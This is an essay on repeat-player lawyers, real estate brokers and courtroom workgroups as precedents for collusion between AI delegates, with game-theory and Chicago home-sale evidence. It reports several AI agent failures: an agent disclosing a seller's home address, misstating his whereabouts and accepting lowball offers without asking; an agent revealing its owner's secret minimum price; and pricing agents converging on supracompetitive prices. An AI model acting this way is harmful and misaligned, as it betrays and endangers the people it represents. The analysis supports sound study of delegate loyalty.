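# Repeat-player lawyers, real estate brokers and courtroom workgroups as human precedents for collusion between AI delegates

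## What it means for delegates to collude against the people they represent

A delegate acts for a person or organisation, called the principal, in dealings with others. Brokers and lawyers are delegates who call their principals clients, and some computer programs are now delegates too. Many delegates spend a career on one kind of business in one place, so they meet the same opposing delegates for years, while each client appears only once. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have long suspected that delegates in this position end up serving themselves, or one another, at the client's expense. They have gathered a good deal of evidence for and against this, mostly from home sales, civil lawsuits and the criminal courts.

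Suppose a woman asks $400,000 for her house and after two weeks gets an offer of $385,000. Her broker, who earns 1.5 per cent of the price, urges her to take it. If she holds out for another month and sells for $395,000, she keeps most of the extra $10,000, while he earns an extra $150 and has to run several more viewings. The buyer has a broker too, and the two brokers may well face each other again next month.

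When several thousand people sue the maker of a medical device, a US procedure called multidistrict litigation (MDL) can put one federal judge in charge of all their lawsuits before trial. The judge appoints a few lead lawyers to run the plaintiffs' side, and the one who negotiates for them has probably faced the company's lawyers before. The plaintiffs themselves do not take part in the negotiations. Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, defend such lawyers on the whole, but they grant that everyone involved in the negotiations has a reason to settle: the plaintiffs' lawyers get their fees, the company ends the litigation, and the judge clears the docket.

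In a criminal court, a public defender meets the same prosecutor every morning. They dispose of most of their cases in a few minutes each, by a guilty plea at the going rate. This is the customary sentence for that kind of offence, which insiders know but defendants seldom do. If the defender fights one case to the end, the prosecutor may be less cooperative on the next.

These stories don't prove that anyone did wrong. The $385,000 may be the best offer the house will ever get, the settlement may be generous, and the plea may spare the defendant a worse sentence at trial. The problem starts because the client can't tell whether any of this is true.

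### Clients who come once and delegates who come back

A principal-agent problem arises when one person acts for another, their interests differ somewhat, and the one who acts knows more about what is going on. A home seller, for example, cannot see how hard her broker worked or what the house would have sold for with a more motivated broker. She can pay him by results, complain or fire him, but each remedy works only as well as her information allows. Economists call her resulting loss an agency cost.

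An agency cost can arise with one delegate, but collusion needs at least two. The usual explanation for why two opposing delegates have a shared interest is that they will meet again. The standard reference is a law review article by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which sorts court users into one-shotters and repeat players. One-shotters, such as divorcing spouses, people hurt in car accidents and criminal defendants, go to court rarely. Repeat players, such as insurance companies, finance companies and prosecutors, bring or defend many similar cases. Galanter meant this as a continuum. His ideal repeat player expects more cases to come, has little riding on any one of them, and has the resources to look after its long-run interests. Going to court often is not enough to gain a repeat player's advantages. Galanter remarked that the destitute alcoholic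 was the most common repeat player of all but enjoyed few of them.

Those advantages are considerable. Repeat players write the form contracts, build a reputation for toughness, and can accept losing some cases to do better overall. They also get to know court officials. Galanter quotes an observer of small claims courts who noticed that the clerk was more likely to believe the creditor than the debtor, simply because he knew the creditor and not the debtor.

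Lawyers are repeat players themselves, and Galanter thought that a one-shotter who hires a specialist gains some of their advantages, including expertise, economies of scale and being known at the courthouse. But he also thought that a lawyer whose clients never return has to look elsewhere for lasting relationships. Such a lawyer's "permanent 'client' is the forum, the opposite party", or whoever refers the clients. For the criminal courts he relied on the sociologist Abraham Blumberg, who had written that "accused persons come and go in the court system" while the staff stay on and pursue their careers, and that the defence lawyer has closer ties to the staff than to the accused.

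Galanter called all this speculative and tentative, and it rests on the field studies he had available. Even so, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, described his article as perhaps the most influential ever published in the law and society field. Its claim about lawyers is best read as a hypothesis about where a delegate's loyalty is likely to drift, since Galanter mostly lacked evidence on whether it does drift and how much the client loses.

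### Software as a delegate

An AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for a principal in dealings with other people or their agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes three roles and two conversations. The principal briefs the agent in one conversation. In the other, which the principal need not watch, the agent talks to a counterparty whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Li works for Pine AI, which sells such an agent for disputes over phone bills and subscriptions.

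Meta's Muse is a present-day example with a large audience. Launched in September 2026, it is a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Within days it had arranged the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that Muse replied instantly when a buyer asked about the listing. The buyer agreed on a price, received Robb's home address, and drove there with his wife and daughter. When he texted from outside, Muse replied that Robb was there, but Robb was out and did not know about the sale. Robb later said that Muse had also accepted lowball offers without asking him. It was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded the permissions Robb had given it when Sood (2026)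 wrote about the episode in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*.

The keyboard's buyer was a man acting for himself, but two AI delegates can collude only if each side has one. That arrangement has occurred too. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a week-long classified market for employees in its San Francisco office. Claude agents did all the buying and selling, with $100 each to spend, and the owners then brought in the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 completed deals. Each agent's counterpart, meaning the delegate acting for the other side, was also Claude.

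### Three tests

Three questions sort all these cases, human and artificial.

1. Loss: did a principal do worse than a loyal delegate could have managed?
2. Coordination: did the delegates on both sides coordinate, openly or tacitly?
3. Gain: did the delegates, or their employers, get something out of it?

Delegates of different principals collude when they coordinate in a way that leaves at least one principal worse off than they would have been with a loyal delegate. A loss without coordination is one-sided disloyalty, in which a delegate falls short because of its own incentives or habits and the counterpart does no more than perhaps take advantage.

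| | Loss to a principal | Coordination across sides | Gain to delegates or employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion between delegates | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| One-sided disloyalty | Yes | No | Often |
| Cooperation that helps both clients | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Price-fixing for the principals | No, outsiders lose | Yes | Sometimes |

This definition is wider than some others in use. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) sets out a common version with three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of a victim. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual meaning as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms, for advantage at the expense of others. Secrecy and rule-breaking fit cartels well enough but fit courthouses badly, because prosecutors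 and defenders trade pleas at the going rate in front of the judge, usually without breaking any law. Intention is also a difficult requirement, since *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI system in the traditional sense. Researchers have some hope of observing loss, coordination and gain in both people and software, because these are matters of conduct and result.

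These tests are not easy to apply. The loss test compares a delegate with an imaginary loyal one, and much of the argument in this field is about what to use in the loyal delegate's place. Having no delegate at all is the wrong comparison, because a delegate can be well worth hiring and still fall short of loyalty. Galanter cites a study of car-accident claims in which people with lawyers recovered more than people without, and clients of negligence specialists recovered more than clients of lawyers in ordinary firms. Yet the specialists are the lawyers who deal with the same insurers again and again.

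Some limits on loyalty are also desirable. Galanter noticed that the sociologist Talcott Parsons had praised lawyers for dividing their allegiance between the client and the legal system, while Blumberg deplored what looks like the same thing. The difference seems to depend on what else the lawyer is loyal to. A lawyer who refuses to hide evidence hurts her client's case, but she is still loyal, because a loyal delegate works within the law. A lawyer who holds back to keep the prosecutor friendly is disloyal.

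A quick settlement may be what the principal wanted. A seller with a new job in another city, for example, may be right to take the $385,000. Galanter reports a survey that asked Detroit residents how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Only 4 per cent of those with a complaint about an expensive purchase wanted justice or vindication of their rights, and none of those with a landlord-tenant problem did. Most wanted an expedient resolution. Among people complaining of discrimination, 31 per cent wanted justice or vindication. A study that counts only dollars or months in prison will miss these preferences.

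A lawyer with many clients raises a harder problem, because a loss to one may be a gain to the rest. An insurance company can drop a weak case to avoid a bad precedent, since all the cases are its own. A plaintiff's lawyer is not allowed to sacrifice one client's case this way, even if it would benefit her clients as a group. Bradt and Rave argue that MDL gives lead lawyers some room to make such trades, which makes them more effective for plaintiffs taken together and more dangerous to any single plaintiff. The loss test has to apply to each principal separately, because averaging across principals can hide a loss to one of them.

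Coordination is hard to establish because two delegates can behave as if they had a pact when they have none. Galanter cites a finding that, for all but the largest injury claims, a lawyer loses money by preparing a case thoroughly and not settling early. If the insurer's adjuster is also under pressure to close files, both will settle quickly with anyone. Better evidence of coordination is a delegate who behaves differently depending on who is on the other side. If a prosecutor remembers last week's favour and a defender counts on that, they are coordinating tacitly, even if they never discuss it.

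The gain can be a fee, an hour saved, goodwill or a safer career. It may also go to the delegate's employer, so the test includes brokerages, law firms and the companies that run AI agents. An AI agent collects no commission, so if anyone profits when it gets its user a worse deal, it is probably the company that runs it. Collusion does not strictly require a gain, since two delegates can settle into a customary price that is bad for their clients and does little for either delegate. But an arrangement that benefits both delegates gives both a reason to continue it, so evidence of gain suggests that the arrangement is more likely to last.

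One-sided disloyalty can hurt repeat players too. Galanter notes that insurers sometimes take large claims to trial when settling would be better for the company as a whole, because a settlement would put some employee's career at risk. The company is the principal, and its own staff fail it without any help from the claimant's lawyer. Li and Shi give an artificial example in which a car owner tells her agent to ask for $15,000, keep her $12,000 minimum secret, and not reveal that she is motivated to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent says $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems pretty motivated. The owner loses at least $500, the gap between the price and her minimum, although the agent and buyer did not conspire against her. Li and Shi trace failures of this kind to training that leaves models inclined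 to defer to whoever is speaking.

Cooperation between opposing delegates often benefits their clients. Two lawyers who trust each other can exchange documents without a court order, which saves both clients the fees. Galanter expected repeat players who deal with each other regularly to stay out of court, because each has too much to lose from a quarrel and informal understandings take the place of lawsuits. Such dealings pass the coordination test and may even earn the delegates more money, since they get through more business. But they fail the loss test, so they are not collusion, even if they look cosy to observers.

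Price-fixing, which most people think of first when they hear the word "collusion", also belongs in a separate category. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* describes AI pricing agents that converge, without human direction, on prices above the competitive level. The sellers who deploy these agents are their principals, and they profit at their customers' expense. An agent that helps its owner overcharge the public may be perfectly loyal, so evidence that it will do so is poor evidence that it would betray its owner.

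Many findings that people cite as precedents for collusion show only that the people represented lost something. The best-known result about real estate brokers is that they get more for their own homes than for their clients'. This is evidence that sellers lose something, but the effort the broker saves is inferred from his commission, and the result doesn't involve the buyer's broker. Similarly, when defendants in a crowded court plead guilty quickly and fare badly, an overworked defender can produce that result without colluding with anyone. To show collusion, a researcher has to compare how the same delegate, representing the same kind of client, acts with a familiar counterpart and with a stranger. Ordinary sales and court records seldom make that comparison easy.

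## Models of agents who meet again while their clients do not

*Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) presents the best-known model of how lawyers who keep facing each other can help or harm their clients. It starts with two people, Able and Baker, who have no lawyers and disagree about how to divide $100. Each has information that the other lacks, some of it helpful to their own case and some of it damaging. They exchange sealed envelopes, with a copy for the judge. A player who cooperates includes everything relevant. A player who defects leaves out the damaging material, and the opponent must then spend $15 to obtain some of it, though never all.

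### The litigation game

If both cooperate, the judge awards each $50. If both defect, the judge still divides the money equally, but each has spent $15 and ends up with $35. If only Baker defects, the judge sees all of Able's weak points and only some of Baker's, and awards $70 to Baker and $30 to Able. Able has also spent $15 and ends up with $15. In the table, Able's result comes first.

| | Baker cooperates | Baker defects |
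|---|---|---|
| Able cooperates | $50, $50 | $15, $70 |
| Able defects | $70, $15 | $35, $35 |

Able does better by defecting whatever Baker does, getting $70 instead of $50 if Baker cooperates and $35 instead of $15 if Baker defects. The same is true for Baker, so both defect and each gets $35, when each could have had $50 if both had cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract would solve the problem if a court could enforce it. Able and Baker can easily agree to limit the number of witnesses they question before trial, but a promise to disclose everything material is hard to write and harder to police. Gilson and Mnookin borrow the distinction between observable and verifiable misconduct from the economist David Kreps. Misconduct is observable if the injured party knows it happened, and verifiable if she can also prove it to a court. A litigant may be sure her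 opponent is withholding something but be unable to prove it to a judge.

Some lawsuits have different payoffs. During the 1970s, New York law capped the interest defendants owed on damages for the time before judgment at 6 per cent, while market rates had reached 21.5 per cent by the end of 1980. A defendant who owed money could profit from every month of delay, so he might prefer a long fight to any other outcome, and then a cooperative lawyer would not serve his interests.

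### How much future cooperation needs

If Able and Baker expected more disputes with each other, each might cooperate now to keep the other cooperating later. This fails if they know how many disputes there will be. Both defect in the last one because there is no later cooperation to protect. Knowing that, they also defect in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation is possible only if they don't know which dispute will be the last.

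Gilson and Mnookin explain this in words, but their payoffs also yield a number. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next dispute compared with the present one. It combines the chance that there will be a next dispute with ordinary impatience about money. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects ever after. Steady cooperation is then worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

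A player who defects now gets $70 today and $35 in each later dispute, which is worth

70 + 35δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 50 ≥ 70(1 − δ) + 35δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (70 − 50)/(70 − 35) = 20/35 ≈ 0.57.

A defector gains $20 today but loses $15 in every later dispute, so cooperation lasts only if δ is at least 20/35. If a dollar next year counts as much as a dollar now, the players need a 57 per cent chance of another dispute each time, or about 1.3 more disputes on average. Two divorce lawyers in the same town can easily expect that many, but the divorcing couple's δ is close to zero.

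The condition becomes stricter when cheating is hard to detect. If the victim finds out only half the time, the expected punishment halves and δ has to reach 20/27.5, or about 0.73. Players can also see cheating where there was none. In a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the winning strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. But two players using tit for tat will keep punishing each other if one of them mistakes a cooperative move for a defection. Gilson and Mnookin cite a later tournament that included such errors, in which tit for tat came eighth out of 13. They think lawsuits are full of such errors, because a lawyer who objects to a demand for documents may be obstructing the case or just doing her job.

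### A lawyer's reputation as a commitment

Clients in a one-time dispute can hire lawyers who will face each other again. Gilson and Mnookin suppose that some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating, while others are "gladiators". Each client names a lawyer before the case begins. A client who sees that the other side has hired a gladiator can still switch at no cost, but nobody can switch later. This makes it safe to choose a cooperative lawyer. If the other client does the same, each gets $50. If not, the client switches to a gladiator and gets $35, the same as if she had hired one at the start. Gilson and Mnookin consider these assumptions roughly realistic because the lawyer's name appears on the first court papers, and because changing lawyers is cheap at the outset but expensive later, when the new one has to learn the case at the client's expense.

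The cooperative lawyer may still be tempted to defect once the case is under way. Her client would gain $20 if she did, and might offer her up to that much. But she could lose the extra fee that clients pay for cooperative lawyers, whose services are worth $15 to each client. If she can charge $5 extra per case, she will turn down the $20 when defecting would lose her that premium on more than four future cases. This can hold even if she rarely meets this opponent again, as long as he tells other lawyers what she did. He is well placed to notice a defection, and he doesn't have to prove it in court.

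Interviews with divorce specialists in Northern California fit this account. Of the five lawyers interviewed in depth, three had cooperative reputations and two had adversarial ones. They all knew each other and readily sorted their colleagues into the same two groups. The cooperative lawyers earned over half their income from cases against fellow members of one professional academy, with whom they usually exchanged documents informally. Gilson and Mnookin call these findings only suggestive. Laboratory experiments have since tested the theory.

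The commitment can look disloyal partway through a case. Suppose the client wants to withhold a document, which is lawful, and the lawyer refuses. The refusal costs the client $20. But she hired the lawyer for that commitment, which makes the case worth $50 to her instead of $35. Gilson and Mnookin thought that American professional rules favoured the client's choice of tactics and made it hard for the lawyer to withdraw, so they proposed that clients agree at the outset to allow withdrawal. One lawyer in this position said "en garde" to his opponent, which saved his reputation but arguably gave away his client's plans. The client's loss should be measured from the day she hired the lawyer, because a study that covers only the middle of the case would count a useful commitment as a betrayal.

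### When lawyers keep a fight going

Lawyers can also use the same arrangement against their clients. Each client relies on her own lawyer to notice when the opposing lawyer misbehaves. If both lawyers bill by the hour, both may prefer a long case, and neither will then report the other. Their collusion can take the form of too much conflict rather than too little, as they exchange needless motions and document demands while each blames the other side. The clients, who expected $50 each, end up with $35 each, and much of the missing $30 goes to the lawyers in fees.

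Gilson and Mnookin thought law firms might help, because a firm has a larger reputation to lose and a reason to watch its lawyers. But firms often divide profits by the revenue each partner brings in, and may promote young lawyers partly on the hours they bill. A lawyer who stirs up conflict then keeps most of the gain, while her colleagues share the damage to the firm's reputation.

A client can also push a cooperative lawyer into defecting, especially if he provides much of her income. Gilson and Mnookin compare this to auditing, where the firm that failed to uncover the fraud at the insurance company Equity Funding got more than 40 per cent of its revenue from that company. A lawyer who gives in harms the opposing client, who trusted her reputation and gets $15, but she does not betray her own client. This is not collusion between delegates, but if it happens often, clients will have no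 reason to hire cooperative lawyers.

### Side deals that no court will enforce

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper for an article published in 1986, models why a supervisor might conceal what he observes. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes it and reports, and a principal pays them both. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an inspector checks a sample. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. Without secret payments, she has a simple solution. She pays the inspector a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and cuts the worker's pay when the inspector finds faults.

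Secret payments ruin this scheme. Suppose the worker loses $100 whenever the inspector reports a bad batch. The inspector earns the same whatever he reports, so even a small favour is enough to keep him quiet. Tirole shows that if the owner has no other information about quality, she would do better not to hire the inspector. More generally, an agent and a supervisor can both profit from a side deal when the agent gains more from a false report than the supervisor loses by making it.

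The owner can make the deal unprofitable by paying the inspector at least $100 for every bad batch he reports, since the worker would then have to offer more than he stands to lose. This is expensive and may tempt the inspector to invent faults. She can also cut the worker's penalty to $30, so a $30 bonus is enough, but then the worker has less reason to be careful. An inspector who owned the profits would have no reason to cover for anyone, but few inspectors could bear that much risk. Tirole thought these difficulties help explain why organisations limit their incentive schemes and rely on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion that they could be bribed to misuse.

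Neither party can sue the other for breaking a secret promise, so they need some other reason to keep it. Suppose the inspector first stays silent, which is worth $100 to the worker, and the worker later returns a favour that costs him $60. The worker comes out $40 ahead each time, but he could keep the whole $100 by never returning the favour. He will return it if the arrangement's future is worth at least $60 to him, which means 40δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 0.6. That is close to the 0.57 that honest cooperation needs in the litigation game, so long acquaintance helps people keep corrupt bargains about as well as useful ones. Tirole suggested that this is one reason organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. As evidence, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers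 and told their superiors little.

A lawyer resembles the inspector in that she tells her client how the other side is behaving and whether its offers are any good. Unlike a factory, however, a lawsuit has two opposing principals, and one may buy the help of the other's lawyer. Hylton (2021), in *Selling Out*, considers a lawyer who passes a client's secrets to an adversary or misleads the client for the adversary's benefit. The adversary often has good reason to bid for such help, while the client seldom realises there is anything to bid for. Hylton uses this to defend a nearly absolute duty of confidentiality. He also proposes that a lawyer who asks a client to accept a conflict of interest should disclose what the other party stands to gain from it.

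Agents can make side deals without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour and stops looking. Two lawyers could have a similar understanding never to examine each other's claims closely. Their files would contain no false statements, and the arrangement would be hard to tell from overwork.

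### Disloyalty without a deal

The fee alone can cause one-sided disloyalty. Suppose a lawyer's contingent fee is one third of whatever her client recovers, and the defendant offers $60,000. If they settle, she gets $20,000 and the client gets $40,000. If she presses on, she expects to recover $90,000 after another 200 hours of work, which she values at $100 an hour. Her share would be $30,000, or $10,000 after subtracting the value of her time, and the client would get $60,000. Pressing on would make the client $20,000 better off and the lawyer $10,000 worse off.

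In *Negotiation, Settlement and the Contingent Fee*, Mnookin (1998) notes that a lawyer on a one-third contingency fee does all the extra work on a case but collects only a third of the return. If a client is offered $60,000 and her lawyer expects to recover $90,000 with 200 more hours of work, the lawyer would earn an extra $10,000, or $50 an hour, half of what she thinks her time is worth. The lawyer would continue only if she expected to recover more than $120,000, while the client would want her to continue for anything above $60,000. Mnookin believes that professional norms and concern for reputation restrain lawyers somewhat. Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato (2024) are less reassured, and argue in *Contingency Fee Conflicts* that these fees lead lawyers to settle cases that their clients should take to trial. The client can refuse a settlement, but she depends on her lawyer for the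 $90,000 estimate. Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser with a stake in the decision can credibly convey only rough information.

Now suppose that the defendant's lawyer knows how the claimant's lawyer gets paid and how much work remains. The claimant's lawyer expects to net $10,000 by pressing on, so she is better off with any settlement above $30,000. The defendant can replace the $60,000 offer with one of $33,000. If the claimant's lawyer persuades her client to accept, she earns $11,000 and the client gets $22,000, which is $38,000 less than the client could expect by holding out. The two lawyers have made no agreement, and the defendant's lawyer is serving his own client well.

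The result reverses if the client makes the decision herself. Bebchuk and Guzman (1996), in *How Would You Like to Pay for That?*, show that a contingent fee then strengthens her bargaining position, because a trial costs her nothing extra and the defendant knows it. They also consider a lawyer who will pay the client out of the lawyer's own pocket to avoid a trial. Defendants make lower offers once they know the lawyer does this. Bebchuk and Guzman assume that lawyers protect their reputations by refusing to make such payments. The table applies their reasoning to the example, with an expected award of $90,000 and 200 hours of work remaining.

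| Who decides, and how the lawyer earns her fee | Lowest offer they would accept |
|---|---|
| Lawyer decides, one-third fee | $30,000 |
| Client decides, pays $100 an hour | $70,000 |
| Client decides, one-third fee, lawyer will pay her to settle | $70,000 |
| Client decides, one-third fee, lawyer will not pay her to settle | $90,000 |

The same fee contract can produce the lowest or the highest price, depending on who controls the decision. Bebchuk and Guzman make no claim about how often the client controls it, and they expect the bargaining advantage to matter less when the lawyer does.

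Other economists doubt that contingent fees always produce hasty settlements. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2002), in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers*, argue that the lawyer may settle too rarely and demand too much, because he would put too little work into a trial and so saves little time by settling. Suppose he receives a one-third fee and would spend only 40 hours on the trial. Settling saves him $4,000 of his time, so he would give up as much as $12,000 of the client's award to avoid the trial. A client paying for 200 hours would give up as much as $20,000. *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority* describes a case in which the plaintiff knows more than the defendant about how a trial would go and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. In that case, the plaintiff does better by letting a contingent-fee lawyer decide whether to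 settle. These results depend on the details of the bargaining, so a contingent fee is not in itself evidence of disloyalty.

### What each model predicts

Each of these explanations implies something different about what happens when a delegate meets a familiar counterpart in place of a stranger.

| Explanation | Speed with a familiar counterpart | Result for clients | What the delegate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
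| Reputation for cooperation | Faster | Better for both after fees | Less work per case, perhaps a higher rate |
| Hourly lawyers prolonging a fight | Slower | Similar award, less after fees | More fees per case |
| Delegates trading easy deals | Faster | Worse for at least one client | Less work, and favours in other cases |
| One-sided disloyalty | No change | Equally poor with strangers | Less work per case |
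| Counterpart has learned the delegate's limit | Perhaps faster | Worse for that delegate's client | A smaller fee if it is a percentage |

Speed is the easiest of these to measure, but familiar lawyers who settle quickly may be either saving their clients money or giving away the clients' claims, and only the clients' results after fees can show which. Fee arrangements help distinguish these explanations, because lawyers who bill by the hour gain from a longer case and lawyers paid a percentage usually gain from a shorter one. If both kinds settle faster with opposing lawyers they know, hourly lawyers are probably not dragging out their cases together.

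Price is harder to interpret because, in a home sale or a money settlement, whatever one client loses on price the other gains. Two delegates therefore cannot cheat both clients on price in the same deal, but they can cheat both by running up fees. They can also take turns, with each giving way on price in some deals and getting the better price in others. A researcher who studies one deal at a time will miss this turn-taking.

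A bad price negotiated with a familiar counterpart does not prove collusion. An insurer's lawyer who has settled 20 cases with the same opposing lawyer may have learned how little she will accept. Collusion becomes more plausible if she gets something in return, such as an unusually good offer for another client.

Gilson and Mnookin also predicted more cooperation where the legal community is small, because lawyers there learn quickly how others behave. By Tirole's reasoning, the same conditions should make side deals easier to sustain, so we can't tell from a town's size whether its lawyers are cooperating for their clients or making deals at their expense. Lawyers and clients also choose each other. In the California interviews, clients who wanted a fight tended to hire combative lawyers ("gladiators"), and cooperative lawyers turned some of those clients away. Lawyers who know and trust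 each other may therefore have less combative clients, and their cases would then go more smoothly even if their relationship made no difference.

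## How real estate agents sell their own homes and their clients'

Any test of loyalty needs a loyal delegate for comparison. A real estate agent selling their own home comes close to being one, because they get nearly all of any increase in price and also bear the burden of waiting for it.

Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, compared agents' homes with clients' homes in about 98,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs. Agents' homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable clients' homes, or about $7,700 at the median price, and took 9.5 days longer to sell.

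### What an extra week is worth to the agent

In the United States a seller signs a contract with a brokerage firm, and one of the firm's agents handles the sale. In the period Levitt and Syverson studied, the usual commission was 6 per cent of the price. The seller's firm and the buyer's firm each took half and passed about half of that to their agents, so the seller's agent received about 1.5 per cent. The agent also paid much of the cost of selling, including advertisements and open houses, and spent time showing buyers around.

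Levitt and Syverson suppose that keeping a house on the market costs the agent $200 a week in money and time. The agent would rather sell today than wait a week for a guaranteed offer that is $13,000 higher, because his 1.5 per cent share of the increase is only $195. The seller of a $300,000 house would gain more than 4 per cent by waiting.

The same arithmetic applies to their main result. An agent who held out 9.5 more days for an extra $7,700 would earn about $115 and spend about $271, leaving him $156 worse off. His client would receive about $7,240 after commission, less whatever it cost her to keep the house for those days. A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee, who also has reason to settle early, keeps about 22 times as much of each extra dollar as the agent does. Some agents will hold out anyway, from conscience or in the hope of referrals, so we can't infer clients' losses from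 the incentive alone.

### Why sellers follow advice they know is biased

A seller can do this arithmetic too, and may well suspect that her agent wants a quick sale. Levitt and Syverson explain why she might still follow his advice, using a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel of an adviser who knows more than the person he advises and wants something slightly different.

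Suppose a seller has an offer and could wait a week for another at no cost to herself. The agent knows what the next offer will be, but the seller knows only that it will be between $20,000 lower and $20,000 higher, with every amount equally likely. The agent will tell her to wait only if the next offer is at least $13,333 higher, which happens one time in six. If he says "wait", she would gain $16,667 on average by waiting, so she should wait. If he says "accept", the next offer would be $3,333 lower on average, so she should accept. She knows that she would gain by waiting in 40 per cent of the cases where he says "accept", but she can't tell which cases those are.

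Following the biased agent's advice is worth about $2,800 more to the seller, on average, than having no advice. A loyal agent, who told her to wait whenever the next offer was higher, would be worth $5,000. She is right to hire the biased agent and listen to him, even though she gains about $2,200 less than she would with a loyal one.

The agent can't help the seller by sounding more enthusiastic about good offers, because he has the same reason to sound enthusiastic about every offer he wants her to take. Levitt and Syverson mention one message she could believe, an offer to pay her some of his own money if she accepts.

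The agent can mislead the seller less when she has other sources of information. If she learned from recent sales nearby that the next offer could be at most $5,000 lower, then even if he advised her to accept, she would expect to gain about $4,200 by waiting and should ignore him. Levitt and Syverson therefore predicted a smaller gap between agents' homes and clients' homes where sellers could find out more for themselves.

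### The Chicago sales

Levitt and Syverson used the database where Chicago agents share listings, which records whether the agent owns the house. Their data covered 98,038 sales in 34 suburbs between 1992 and 2002, of which 3,330 were agents' own homes. They left out homes that sold twice within three years, since the seller had probably bought them to renovate.

Even on the same block, agents' homes sold for an average of $48,445 more than their clients' homes, largely because agents live in bigger and newer houses, so a simple comparison is misleading. After Levitt and Syverson adjusted for size, city and year, agents' homes sold for 4.8 per cent more and took 17 days longer to sell. Adjusting for features such as fireplaces, age and style as well reduced the differences to 4.2 per cent and 11 days. They then added words from the advertisements, such as "granite" and "foreclosure", and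 compared houses only with others on the same block, which gave final estimates of 3.7 per cent and 9.5 days. A further check, which compared each agent's own sales with the same agent's sales for clients, gave 2.9 per cent and 6.5 days.

They tested the prediction about information by dividing the sales by how similar the houses on a street were and by when they sold. A seller on a street of nearly identical houses can learn what hers is worth from the neighbours' sales. Sellers could also learn more as the internet spread, since the Chicago Tribune's website published sale prices.

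| Homes compared | Agents' premium | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Moderately varied blocks | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| Listed 1992–95 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| Listed 1996–99 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| Listed 2000–02 | 2.9% | 2.5 |

The comparison between blocks is the better evidence, because it is hard to see why patience or good taste would matter less on a uniform street. The comparison over time is weaker because the market changed as well as the technology. Levitt and Syverson estimate that a similar house sold about 45 days faster in 2000 than in 1993, which left little time for anyone to hold out. In 2000–02 agents still got 2.9 per cent more for their own homes, but the extra wait was only 2.5 days, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Bad advice to sell quickly can't easily explain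 a premium that came with so short a wait.

### Better houses, less effort or more patience

Agents may own nicer houses in ways the database doesn't record. Levitt and Syverson answer that nicer houses should sell faster, while agents' homes took 9.5 days longer to sell. But their own estimates suggest that some kinds of quality go with a longer wait. Houses advertised with the word "granite" sold for nearly 10 per cent more and took 12 days longer, though houses described as "immaculate" sold 13 days faster. The slower sales therefore don't rule out the possibility that agents' houses were better.

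Another possibility is that agents work less hard for clients. An agent who neglects a client's house will bring in fewer and worse offers, so it should sell for less and take longer to sell. In Chicago, clients' homes sold for less but faster than agents' own. This is good evidence that lack of effort was not the only cause, but that evidence depends entirely on the difference in speed.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the difference in selling time. In *Conflicts between principals and agents*, Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005) studied Texas sales from 1998 to 2002, a period that overlaps with the Chicago study. They found a similar premium of about 4.5 per cent, but agents' homes took about as long to sell as clients'. Without a difference in speed, the premium could come from laziness, hasty advice or both. In a follow-up on condominiums, which vary less than houses,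 they found a premium of 3 to 7 per cent, and agents' units took about 3 per cent longer to sell.

Differences in patience explain little of the gap. An extra 3.7 per cent for waiting 9.5 days is a return of about 140 per cent a year, and few clients are impatient enough to refuse it. Even if sellers demanded 20 per cent a year, a high rate, the agents' advantage would shrink only to 3.2 per cent. There is also little reason to think agents are better placed to risk waiting for a higher offer, since a fall in house prices would hurt both their income and the value of their home.

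### Why the premium has shrunk

Later studies have mostly found a smaller premium. Broxterman and Zhou (2022), in *Information Frictions in Real Estate Markets*, review this work and conclude that better methods have cut the estimate from about 4 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. They think the premium may disappear as methods improve further. At Levitt and Syverson's median price of $208,000, 1.5 per cent is about $3,100, of which the agent's share would be $47.

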